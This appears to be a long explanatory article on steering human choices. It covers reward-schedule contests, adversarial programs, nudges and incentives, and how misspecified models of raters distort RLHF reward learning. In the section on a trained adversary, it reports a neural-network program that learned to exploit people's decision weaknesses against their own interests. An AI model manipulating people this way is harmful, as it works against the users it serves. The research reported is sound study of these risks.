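In the contest that Dan and Loewenstein announced, designers competed to draw people to one of two options, the target, although each option had to carry 25 rewards. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online job marketplace. Each person received 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for every reward found in 100 choices. After each choice, participants saw whether it had earned a reward, but not whether the other option would have. They didn't know the designer's aim or that the two options carried equal numbers of rewards.

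Dan and Loewenstein wanted to know whether mathematical models of learning, an approach they call choice engineering, would steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. In the fixed track, designers set all the rewards in advance and every participant got the same schedule. In the adaptive track, a program placed each reward based on the person's earlier choices.

One such rule is that first impressions persist, so a designer might put the target side's rewards at the start and the other side's at the end. An engineer would instead have a computer search the possible schedules (there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed ones) for one that works well on simulated people. Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein tried both approaches on a simulated learner that used a standard model called Q-learning. The learner kept a running estimate of how often each side gave a reward and usually chose the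 side with the higher estimate.

| How the designer chose the schedule | Target choices, fixed | Target choices, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, other side's last | 55% | not applicable |
| Tuned to the learner's true model | 64% | 70% |
| Tuned to a different model | 53% | 52% |

The engineer easily beat the rule of thumb when the model was right, but did slightly worse than the rule of thumb when it was wrong. Adapting to the learner's choices didn't help when the model was wrong.

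### A schedule built from a model

The "different model" in the table was CATIE, which stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) credits it to Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev. It combines four tendencies:

- Contingent average: the person recalls earlier occasions when the last few results were the same as now, and picks the side that paid better right after them.
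- Trend: she stays with a side whose payoffs are improving and leaves one whose payoffs are getting worse.
- Inertia: she repeats her last choice.
- Exploration: she tries a side whatever it has paid so far.

The first tendency makes the timing of rewards important. Suppose the target has usually given a reward after two blanks in a row. After two more blanks, someone who chooses by contingent average expects a reward and stays. A Q-learner would lower its estimate of the target after each blank and become more likely to leave. Real people also depart from simple reinforcement in the short run. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports that a good outcome makes people choose an option more often in the long run, but can briefly make them choose the best option less often.

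To turn the model into a schedule, an engineer simulates people who choose in these ways, compares how often they pick the target under different arrangements of the 50 rewards, and submits the best arrangement found. Hebrew University reports that the CATIE-based schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone. A schedule tuned to CATIE had barely changed the simulated Q-learner's choices, so its success with people suggests that they learn more like CATIE than like Q-learning.

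### A schedule built on a pattern

Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, then PhD students, entered both tracks. For the fixed track they used rules of thumb, such as rewarding the target early. They also guessed that people seldom switch right after a reward, which would make that a good time to assign a reward to the non-target option. Their best fixed schedule drew about 64% of choices to the target, according to *Behind RaCaS*, Shani-Narkiss's account of the project. Colleagues who tried the schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic. The two students began to suspect that people would stay with an option because it fit a pattern they thought they understood.

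They built their adaptive program around this idea and called it RaCaS, for Regularity as Carrot and Stick. It works as follows.

1. At first, every second choice of the target pays. The person soon notices.
2. The gap between rewards then grows in small steps and later shrinks again, so there is always a new pattern to discover and confirm.
3. If she tries the other side, the sequence stops. It starts again only once she has gone back to choosing the target steadily.
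4. If she makes ten unrewarded choices in a row, the program switches to an easier sequence to win her back.
5. The program places the other side's rewards on choices where the target is also due to pay. Any that remain go at the end.

| Choices | How often the target pays a person who stays with it |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every 2nd choice |
| 12–25 | Every 3rd |
| 26–40 | Every 4th |
| 41–60 | Every 5th |
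| 61–80 | Every 4th |
| 81–100 | Every 3rd |

Step 5 works around the rule that both sides must have 25 rewards. By the thirtieth choice, a person who has followed the sequence expects a reward after three blanks. She is then least likely to try the other side, so the program can put a reward there with little risk that she will find it.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that the 262 people steered by RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time on average. Two slightly different versions of the program scored 70.4% and 69.2%, and both beat every other entry in either track. The average was 1.16 standard deviations above an even split, which implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If those scores followed a bell curve, about one person in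 eight chose the target less than half the time.

It is less clear that the pattern itself made people prefer the target. People who followed the pattern rarely tried the other side, and the program placed that side's rewards on trials when they were likely to choose the target, so the other side was rewarded less often when they did try it. An ordinary reinforcement learner would come to prefer the target too, much as commuters gave up the new bus route after a bad start in the hot-stove example. Separating the two explanations would require a program that hides the other side's rewards equally well but rewards the target at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish a liking for predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty.

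### Two lessons from one contest

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that choice engineering was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, in the same journal that year, conclude that a qualitative insight about people outperformed every other entry. The two conclusions most likely conflict because they refer to different tracks. A CATIE-based schedule can be the best fixed schedule while RaCaS is the best overall.

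Neither result shows whether models or psychological principles work better. RaCaS beat the leading fixed schedule by about 5 points, but only RaCaS could respond to each person's choices. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulation, a designer with the right model gained 6 points from being able to adapt. An adaptive program based on CATIE might therefore have matched RaCaS. *Behind RaCaS* reports that in the fixed track, where both approaches had the same limits, the results of the students' best intuitive schedule were not significantly different from the winner's. Hebrew University's claim that the model beat intuition may still be true of intuitive entries in general.

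The theories are also closer than the two papers suggest. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on rewards cannot account for an attraction to regularity. But a person who chooses by contingent average looks for regularities to predict the next reward, and RaCaS supplies them. The model leaves out the possibility that she enjoys the pattern for its own sake.

### What the preference cost

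People under RaCaS collected about 25.4 of the 50 rewards on average, about the same as the 25 expected from choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly, choosing the target 40% to 60% of the time, collected 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. Under the other programs and schedules, people who split their choices this evenly collected 30.6, and everyone else collected 28.6.

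Part of the difference arose at the end of the session, when the program had to place all its remaining rewards on the other side, where people still willing to look found them. The even choosers may also have been more attentive to begin with, so the difference doesn't prove that steering made each strongly biased person miss 3.4 rewards. But the participants were trying to collect as many rewards as possible, and the designer's success in steering them worked against that goal.

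A difference of 3.4 rewards was worth only 3.4 cents, and people might search harder if they stood to lose $34. The contest also did not test whether the preference would last after the program stopped. Target choices rose through most of the session, but the program was actively maintaining the pattern during that time.

### A trained adversary

Two people designed RaCaS from a hunch about human nature. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a computer could find a comparable strategy without such a hunch, using a three-stage method.

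1. They trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people who had already done the competition's task. Given someone's history of choices and rewards, the network predicts her next choice.
2. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this simulated person. The adversary decided where to place the rewards, again with 25 on each side, and scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. This stage needs a great many practice games, far more than real volunteers could play.
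3. Finally, the adversary played against 157 new people. The network followed each person's choices to keep track of what she had probably learned, and the adversary used this to place the next reward.

The new people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated person. The adversary did worse with the new people because the network was an imperfect copy of them, or because the two groups of people differed. The adversary had learned to place rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it next, and on the other side when she was unlikely to choose that side. Against a simulated Q-learner, it placed only a few of the target's rewards in the first half, enough to keep the learner's chance of choosing the target at around 70% to 80%. Toward the end, it used up the other side's rewards and rewarded the target more often to cancel their effect.

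The adversary reached about the same score as RaCaS under the same constraint, although nobody had designed it to offer an attractive pattern. The two experiments used different groups of people, so the match may be a coincidence. The match is still a reason to think that hiding the other side's rewards accounts for much of RaCaS's success.

The same method worked on two other kinds of decision. In a test of self-control, people had to press a key when they saw one signal and hold back when they saw another. They made almost 25% more mistakes when the adversary chose the order of the signals than when the order was random. In the third experiment, people repeatedly decided how much money to entrust to the adversary, which received a multiple of it and chose how much to return. One version of the adversary was designed to end up with as much money as possible and another to produce a fair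 split, and each moved people as its designers intended. Both versions used the same method for finding people's weaknesses and differed only in their goal, so the choice of goal can affect who is better off.

### Detecting hidden steering

The people in these games could not have known that a program was placing the rewards against them. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an auditor to detect this from a record of someone's choices.

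George and colleagues fit a neural network with only four internal units to the record. The auditor then calculates where the person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening, for instance if she kept choosing one option and getting nothing. They call this a fixed point and measure it in log-odds. In ordinary play it was −0.24, or a 44% chance of choosing the option. Under an adversary it was +1.11, or 75%. A steered person would thus keep choosing an option that had stopped giving rewards. The auditor flags anyone whose fixed point lies outside the range seen in people who have not been steered.

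The two accounts of the work differ on how broad the change is. George and colleagues say the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's responses, but a second version of *Attractor Inversion* reports that only the responses to missing rewards shifted significantly in the two-option game.

The experimenters also claim to predict who is easy to steer, because people's fixed points before steering correlate with their susceptibility at −0.60. If they measured susceptibility as the change from that same fixed point, some of the correlation would appear even if steering had no effect, because someone whose fixed point looks low by chance at first will seem to rise afterwards.

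An audit of real websites could also flag many people by mistake, because steering may be rare. Suppose that 100 of a site's 10,000 users are being steered, and that the test catches 80 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. That adds 495 false positives, so only about one in seven flagged users has been steered. A user's preference can also drift because an option has improved or she has formed a habit. An unusual record would justify looking at the site's reward rules, but it wouldn't prove manipulation.

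### Paying people to stay off drugs

Clinics that treat drug dependence have used much larger rewards than a cent, for months at a time. In contingency management, a patient receives vouchers or prizes for each urine sample that shows no recent drug use. In *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* (1994), Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested a schedule somewhat like RaCaS, except that the patients knew the rules.

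The first clean sample earned a voucher worth $2.50, and each further clean sample in a row earned $1.25 more than the last. Every three in a row also earned a $10 bonus. The twentieth clean sample in a row earned $26.25, but a positive or missing sample sent the value back to $2.50, so a lapse at that point cost the patient much more than that day's voucher. Someone who gave 36 clean samples over 12 weeks could earn $997.50.

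All 40 patients received the same counselling, and half of them also received these vouchers. Over the 24 weeks of treatment, the longest unbroken period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other group. Fifteen of the 20 people in the voucher group (75%) completed treatment, compared with 8 of the 20 (40%) in the other group.

Later reviews disagree about how long the benefit lasts. *Prize-Based Contingency Management for the Treatment of Substance Abusers* (Lois Benishek and colleagues, 2014) pooled trials in which patients earned prize draws for clean samples. The average effect was 0.46 standard deviations at the end of treatment and 0.33 up to three months later. At six months it was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment* (Meredith Ginley and colleagues, 2021) combined 23 trials of vouchers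 and prizes that tested patients after the rewards ended, typically about 24 weeks later. The odds of a clean test were 1.22 times as high among patients who had received rewards. If 30% of the comparison patients were clean, about 34% of the rewarded patients would be.

Ginley and colleagues had more trials, so a small lasting benefit seems more likely than none. Either way, most of the effect disappears once the rewards stop, as the noisy-rational model predicts for any payment that doesn't change a person's underlying values.

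The treatment can still be worthwhile. A patient who goes three months without cocaine is at lower risk during that time and may work more steadily, whatever happens afterward. The patients had also come to the clinic for help in quitting, so the vouchers pushed them toward their own goal, whereas RaCaS was designed to keep its players from getting something they wanted.

### Nine cents for going back to the gym

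In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists designed the programmes. Because they all ran at the same time and used the same measure, their results are much easier to compare than those of separate studies.

About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave members points worth 9 cents for coming back after they had missed a planned workout. It added about 0.4 visits a week, or between one and two over the whole programme. The reward is far too small to pay for anyone's time, so it probably worked as a reminder or as encouragement to treat one missed session as a minor lapse. A voucher schedule that resets after a lapse instead penalises the lapse. The two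 would suit different problems, because missing one workout does little harm, while a single use of cocaine can restart an addiction.

After the four weeks, only about four of the 54 programmes (8%) still had a significant effect, and chance alone could produce one or two. The extra trips from Andor, Flintz and Vance's free tickets faded too. Four weeks may be too short to form a habit, or members may have needed continued points and text messages to keep going more often.

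Milkman and colleagues also asked outside judges to forecast which programmes would work best, and the forecasts failed. Intuition worked well for Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem, but a sponsor evidently cannot rely on it. The contest's organisers could identify a good hunch only because they had tested it against the others on thousands of people.

The members had signed up for a programme to help them exercise, so they presumably saw the extra visits as an improvement. But the study counted visits, and one more visit a fortnight may not improve anyone's health much.

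### The fine that made parents later

A financial incentive can also change behaviour in the wrong direction. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents regularly collected their children after closing time and a teacher had to wait with them. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. Six centres then began to charge 10 shekels (about $3) for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late, and the other four changed nothing.

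In the centres with the fine, the number of late parents roughly doubled over the following weeks, while in the others it hardly changed. The six centres dropped the fine after about 12 weeks, but lateness stayed at its new level.

The usual explanation is that parents had felt they owed it to the teachers to be on time, but once lateness had a price, they felt free to pay it. Suppose the embarrassment of being late had been as unpleasant to a parent as losing $5. If a $3 fine removes the embarrassment, being late becomes less unpleasant than before, by the equivalent of $2. The steering theorems leave out such effects.

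Lateness stayed the same after the fine was removed. If parents had come to treat the fine as a price, lateness should have risen again when the price fell to zero, unless the embarrassment returned. Gneezy and Rustichini offer a second explanation that fits this result better. Before the fine, parents didn't know what a centre would do if they were often late, and it might have refused to keep their child. They learned from the small fine that nothing worse was likely to happen, and they still knew this after it was removed.

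The experiment covered only ten centres, and a fine of $30 might well have brought parents in on time. It shows that a small penalty can backfire, not that penalties usually do. It also shows that a lasting change isn't always a success. Most of the gym programmes had no detectable effect once they ended, whereas the fine led to a lasting increase in lateness, the opposite of what the centres wanted. The parents may have been better off, since they had bought extra time cheaply, but the teachers who had to stay late were not.

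### How well nudges work

Two papers published in 2022 reached different conclusions about nudges from the same collection of studies. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues, in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, put the average at 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite the 0.04 estimate as one reason to study steering under controlled conditions.

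The two teams treated unpublished studies differently. Suppose many researchers test a useless nudge, each with two groups of 100 people. A result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is about 0.28 or larger, and about one study in 40 will produce an effect that large in the nudge's favour by chance. If journals print only those studies, the published effects will average about 0.33. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this kind of bias in their data but reported the uncorrected average as their main result. Maier and colleagues estimated how many unfavourable results were missing and corrected for them.

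No correction can recover the missing studies, so any estimate of the true average depends on assumptions about them. Trials provide better evidence when their results are available regardless of what they show. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full records of two American organisations that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. The smaller effect is still clearly above zero, and a letter or an email costs so little that it may be well worth sending.

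An average also hides large differences between nudges. A 2024 trial by Milkman and colleagues, with 3.66 million customers of an American pharmacy chain, found that text-message reminders raised the share who got a COVID-19 booster within a month by about one percentage point, a relative increase of 21%. Also offering a free ride to the pharmacy added nothing. Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans (2020) ran five field experiments with nearly 69,000 employees of a large organisation, using letters, emails, small incentives and personal travel plans to discourage them from driving to work alone. None of these had a detectable benefit. Commuting may be harder to change than vaccination because people have to decide how to travel every morning.

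RaCaS's effect of 1.16 standard deviations is weak evidence that hidden reward schedules are far more powerful than nudges, because much of the gap between it and these figures comes from how the contest measured behaviour. Averaging each person's 100 choices removes most of the chance variation, so the same shift looks larger in standard deviations. For a single choice, a move from 50% to 70% is an effect of about 0.4. The contest also made steering easy, because the two options were equally good and people had no reason to prefer either beforehand.

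Defaults are often described as the strongest nudge, and the standard example is automatic enrolment in pensions. Far more new workers join a savings plan when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up. But James Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Than We Thought?*, found that automatic enrolment raised savings by only about 0.6% of income in the long run, because some workers who were not enrolled automatically joined within a few years anyway, and many of those who were enrolled changed jobs and withdrew the money. Whether the extra saving made workers better off depends on what they gave up for it. Someone who was paying interest on a credit card might have done better to clear the debt first.

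## What assumptions about human rationality do to AI training

An employer who enrols workers in a pension has already decided that they should save more. But developers of AI systems often can't say in advance what a good answer looks like, so they estimate it from people's choices. This is called reward inference, and it requires an assumption about how those choices relate to what people value. If the assumption is wrong, the system learns to pursue something people don't want.

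### Where the noisy-rational model enters the training

RLHF usually has three stages.

1. The system writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score. They adjust it until the differences between scores predict the raters' picks as well as possible.
3. They then train the original system to write answers that get higher scores.

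The second stage needs a formula that turns scores into predicted picks. Developers normally use the noisy-rational model, which in this setting also goes by the name Bradley–Terry:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

They choose the scores that minimise

loss = −(sum over all comparisons of ln P(the answer that the rater picked))

A pick that the formula gave a 62% chance adds 0.47 to the loss, and one that it gave a 38% chance adds 0.97. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the loss has no definite meaning until someone specifies P. Every developer who trains a system this way has therefore assumed something about how raters choose. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but Xing (2026) notes in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that the best known of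 them keeps the same link between choices and rewards.

For a single pair of answers, the loss is lowest when the predicted share of picks for each answer matches the observed share. Training therefore treats the log-odds of the picks as the difference in value between the two answers, as an observer did with the commuter's bus rides.

### A taste for length

Suppose a short answer is worth 0.5 more than a long, padded one, but raters add 1.0 to whichever answer is longer. The long answer then seems 0.5 better to them. With β at 1, it wins 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%, of comparisons. The reward model scores the long answer 0.5 above the short one, when it should score it 0.5 below.

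| Number of comparisons | Estimated lead of the longer answer | Chance that most picks favour the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5, give or take 0.7 | 22% |
| 101 | 0.5, give or take 0.2 | under 1% |
| 10,001 | 0.5, give or take 0.02 | practically zero |

The developers might get the right ranking by luck from nine comparisons, but with ten thousand they will almost certainly get the wrong one. Changing β for all raters doesn't help, because the longer answer's estimated lead is 0.5 / β, which is positive for every positive β.

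The developers can't find the problem by checking how well the formula fits, either. Xing shows that if raters' bias towards an answer depends only on the answer itself, the noisy-rational model fits their choices perfectly, but each score is the answer's true value plus the bias. The third stage then rewards the system for writing longer answers.

### How consistent raters are

If raters' inconsistency were all noise, more comparisons would average it out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 cases. The people who chose repeatedly between gambles agreed with themselves 81% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard, the formula used for the gambles would imply from the 68% figure that a rater picks her usual favourite 80% of the time.

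When participants had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases, or 59%. Choosing at random would give about 50%, and 29 cases are too few to rule that out. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs in which someone had called one answer much better.

Raters can agree more often when a task has checkable answers. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people labelled 100 pairs, choosing from four labels. All three chose the same label for 70 pairs, and each chose a different label for only 5. Their agreement was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers take this as evidence that the task was not a matter of taste, so raters comparing the tone of two letters may well agree less.

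High agreement doesn't show that raters are right. In the length example, two raters pick the same answer 53% of the time. If they added 3.0 for length instead of 1.0, the worse answer would win 92% of comparisons and the raters would agree 86% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a measure of annotators' inconsistency to test whether their preferences are valid, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would look perfectly consistent.

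Some raters also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they favoured. Such answers might be highly consistent and still not show what the raters would choose for themselves.

### When a program mistakes bias for noise

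Robotics researchers were inferring rewards from how people drive or move long before most people had used a chatbot. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to find out how much a wrong model of the person affects this inference. They simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so an estimate of it can't be checked. Each simulated person had a known reward and a known bias, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control. A program used the person's actions to update the probability of each possible reward.

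When the program treated a biased person as noisy-rational, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour. Suppose, for example, that someone can take a modest prize nearby or walk to a distant one, which is equally likely to be large or worthless. She is so short-sighted that she always takes the nearby prize. A noisy-rational model might predict that she takes it 10% of the time if the distant prize is large and 90% of the time if it is worthless.

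- After she takes the nearby prize once, the program lowers the probability that the distant one is large from 50% to 10%.
- After she has done so three times, the probability is about 0.1%.

In half of these cases the distant prize is large, but the program puts the probability of that near zero. A program with the right model would have kept it at 50%, because her choices carry no information about a prize she never considers.

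Chan and colleagues also found that bias can help a program infer a person's reward if the program models the bias correctly. In one simulation, a driver approached a gap between two cars, and the program had to work out which of four rewards the driver was pursuing. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the gap in much the same way under all four, so her driving revealed almost nothing about her reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little to her, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. A program with a correct model of how far ahead she planned learned about as much from her driving as it would have from being told which two of the four rewards to consider.

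The same thing happened in small artificial worlds with 64 possible rewards. Every kind of bias except one, modelled on prospect theory, was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality. Noise helped because it reveals how strong someone's preferences are. Other biases helped when they made behaviour depend more on what the person wanted. The woman who always takes the nearby prize is biased too, but her behaviour never varies, so it reveals nothing about the distant one.

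The program didn't need an exact model of the person to do better than it did with the noisy-rational model. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough, and a program that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed none. But the program did need a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

These results show what can go wrong but not how often. Chan and colleagues gave their program the correct description of each bias, which developers don't have for real people. They also mention that an earlier attempt to learn people's biases with neural networks improved very little on the noisy-rational assumption.

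### How fast the errors grow

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. This matters to developers because no model of a person will ever be perfect. Suppose a program sees someone set a dial once, to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would normally suggest that she likes high settings, but suppose people who like the lowest settings are also oddly drawn to a tiny interval around 0.9. A model that omits this attraction is almost exactly right about their behaviour overall, yet it leads the program to infer nearly the opposite of what she wants.

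The example is contrived, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result for people whose behaviour changes smoothly with their rewards:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between model and person

The divergence (Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the model's predicted choice probabilities are from the real ones, and it is zero when they match. The constant c measures how clearly the person's actions distinguish one reward from another. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so a better model of the person gives a tighter limit. Roughly, the result requires that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which a condition of this kind fails.

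In the length example, the error in the reward equals the part of the raters' preference for length that the developers don't account for. If the developers account for 0.6 of the 1.0, the remaining error of 0.4 is smaller than the true difference of 0.5, so the better answer scores 0.1 higher. An imperfect correction can therefore be enough to rank the answers correctly.

Hong and colleagues tested their result with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then tried to infer the pad's position from the imitation. They began with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and moved it step by step toward the imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as they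 did so, with no sign that a small mistake in the model caused a large one in the inferred reward.

This is a modest test, because the unknown reward was a single number and the "player" was a program. The theorem also assumes that one reward fits the data better than any other. That assumption fails in the cases covered by Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate wants from biases.

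### People who are still learning

Both studies mostly treat how a person chooses as fixed, although a commuter who is new to a city gets better at choosing with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* works out what an observer can infer from her choices without seeing how her journeys turned out.

If the person being observed is a no-regret learner, the observer can find out which option is best by assuming each day that whatever she chose the day before is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than her regret, so the average shortfall per day also tends to zero.

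The observer, who only watches, can't learn how much better that option is. Suppose the commuter drives every morning. She has no regret if driving is worth 1 and the bus is worth nothing, and none if the two are worth the same. Her choices are identical in both cases, so no method can infer the right values in both, however many mornings the record covers. The payer who kept shifting money between the bus and the car could measure the gap for a no-regret learner, but only because the payments changed.

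A noisy-rational learner reveals more. If the commuter's estimates of the bus and the car gradually approach their true values while β stays the same, the observer can still use the log-odds of her choices to estimate how much more one option is worth to her than the other.

This estimate is off partly because of chance in her choices and partly because she misjudged the options on the first mornings. If her misjudgements add up to at most √T dollars over T mornings, they average at most 10 cents a morning over 100 mornings and 1 cent over 10,000. Both errors shrink with more mornings, though more slowly if she rarely takes one of the options.

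However, the method works only if the observer knows β and the learner's estimates approach the truth, and both conditions are demanding. The commuters who gave up a better bus route after an unlucky start don't meet the second condition. An observer who copied them would also conclude that driving was better. The paper acknowledges that noisy rationality doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, since a perfectly noisy-rational person would have to know the value of every option.

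### Changing the model of the rater

Developers who know that raters are biased could build the bias into their formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* keeps the noisy-rational formula but gives every comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. A higher probability lowers the β for that comparison, which reduces the comparison's influence on the scores.

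Suppose three picks favour a biased answer and one favours the correct answer. If all four have the same β, the best-fitting scores put the biased answer ahead by 1.1 / β. If the judge recognises the biased picks, and they get a β of 0.1 while the other pick gets 0.9, the best-fitting scores put the correct answer ahead by about 1.7. Varying β between picks can therefore reverse the ranking, which no single β can do.

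The researchers tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 known biases. They paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased one and simulated raters who usually picked the biased answer. They then trained a language model on these picks and measured how often it answered new questions correctly. Before this training, it answered 42.4% of them correctly.

| Biased picks for each correct pick | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
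|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and randomly assigned values did about as badly as a fixed β of 1 when biased picks outnumbered correct ones by three to one. The improvement depended heavily on how often the judge recognised the bias. Compared with a fixed β, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

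Real raters would be harder to correct. The researchers had correct answers and used 20 labelled examples of each bias to tune the judge. If a judge also favoured long answers, it would leave the length example unchanged. The researchers also acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides which human preferences count. That risk is small when someone has made an error in probability, but much larger when raters simply like long answers.

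Xing changes the formula in a different way, to allow for limited attention:

log-odds of picking A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The default covers habits such as picking the first answer or the one in a familiar format. Attention acts as β, but it varies from pair to pair. A 50–50 split can then mean either that two answers are equally good or that one is much better but raters missed the difference, such as a subtle error in the other. The standard formula treats both cases as a tie.

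Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters are right about each pair. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and raters compare each pair 100 times. They easily see that B is better than C because the two are laid out alike, but they find it hard to compare A with either.

| Pair | Attention | Wins for the better answer | Wins for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
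| A and B | 0.4 | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 2.0 | 88 | 12 |

When raters compare all pairs equally often, the noisy-rational model ranks answers by their total wins. B has 128 wins, A has 120 and C has 52, so the model ranks B first, even though A is the best answer and won most of its comparisons with both B and C.

Collecting more picks doesn't correct this ranking. It can make up for low attention when comparing a single pair, but many more picks are needed. Xing proves that the number of picks needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention. If two answers differ in value by 1 and the developers accept a 5% risk of error, they need at least 4 picks when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

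Xing looked for uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score for each model explained the votes, the log-odds around any cycle of models (A against B, B against C, C against A) would add up to zero, apart from chance. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the pattern didn't fit any set of scores, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. Chance alone would rarely produce this much misfit (p = 0.008), but the misfit is small and weakens when tied votes count as half a win. It could also arise because the site combines votes from different people on different questions. The result is therefore better evidence that single scores don't fully explain the votes than that uneven attention is the cause, and it doesn't show that the site's rankings are badly wrong.

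If picks can't separate attention from value, developers need another measurement. Xing suggests recording how long raters take. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their response times indicated the size of the difference, which a single pick hardly does. It is less clear that this would work for chatbot answers, because the difference between the bars was visible, whereas a rater who overlooks a false claim may decide quickly and without doubt.

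### Changing the rater

Developers can try to get raters to choose as the formula assumes, instead of fitting the formula to raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with a simple delivery game in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants learned these rules, then watched pairs of short clips and said which they preferred.

The usual formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total score. An alternative assumes that they prefer the clip with the better decisions, measured by how little each move loses compared with the best available move. The two assumptions can predict different preferences. For example, a vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from the destination may have the higher score so far, although it made the worse decisions.

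The researchers tried to push people toward each of these rules in three ways. They displayed the relevant figure next to each clip, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the question. For total score, they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For decision quality, they replaced it with "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Moved people toward total score? | Moved people toward decision quality? |
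|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

Displaying the figure worked, but developers can't do this because they would have to know the reward they are trying to infer. Teaching is feasible, but the researchers suspect that people who learned to calculate decision quality in one game were too tired to do so in another. Changing the question is easy, but the effects are small and hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to push people toward one rule significantly moved them toward a different one.

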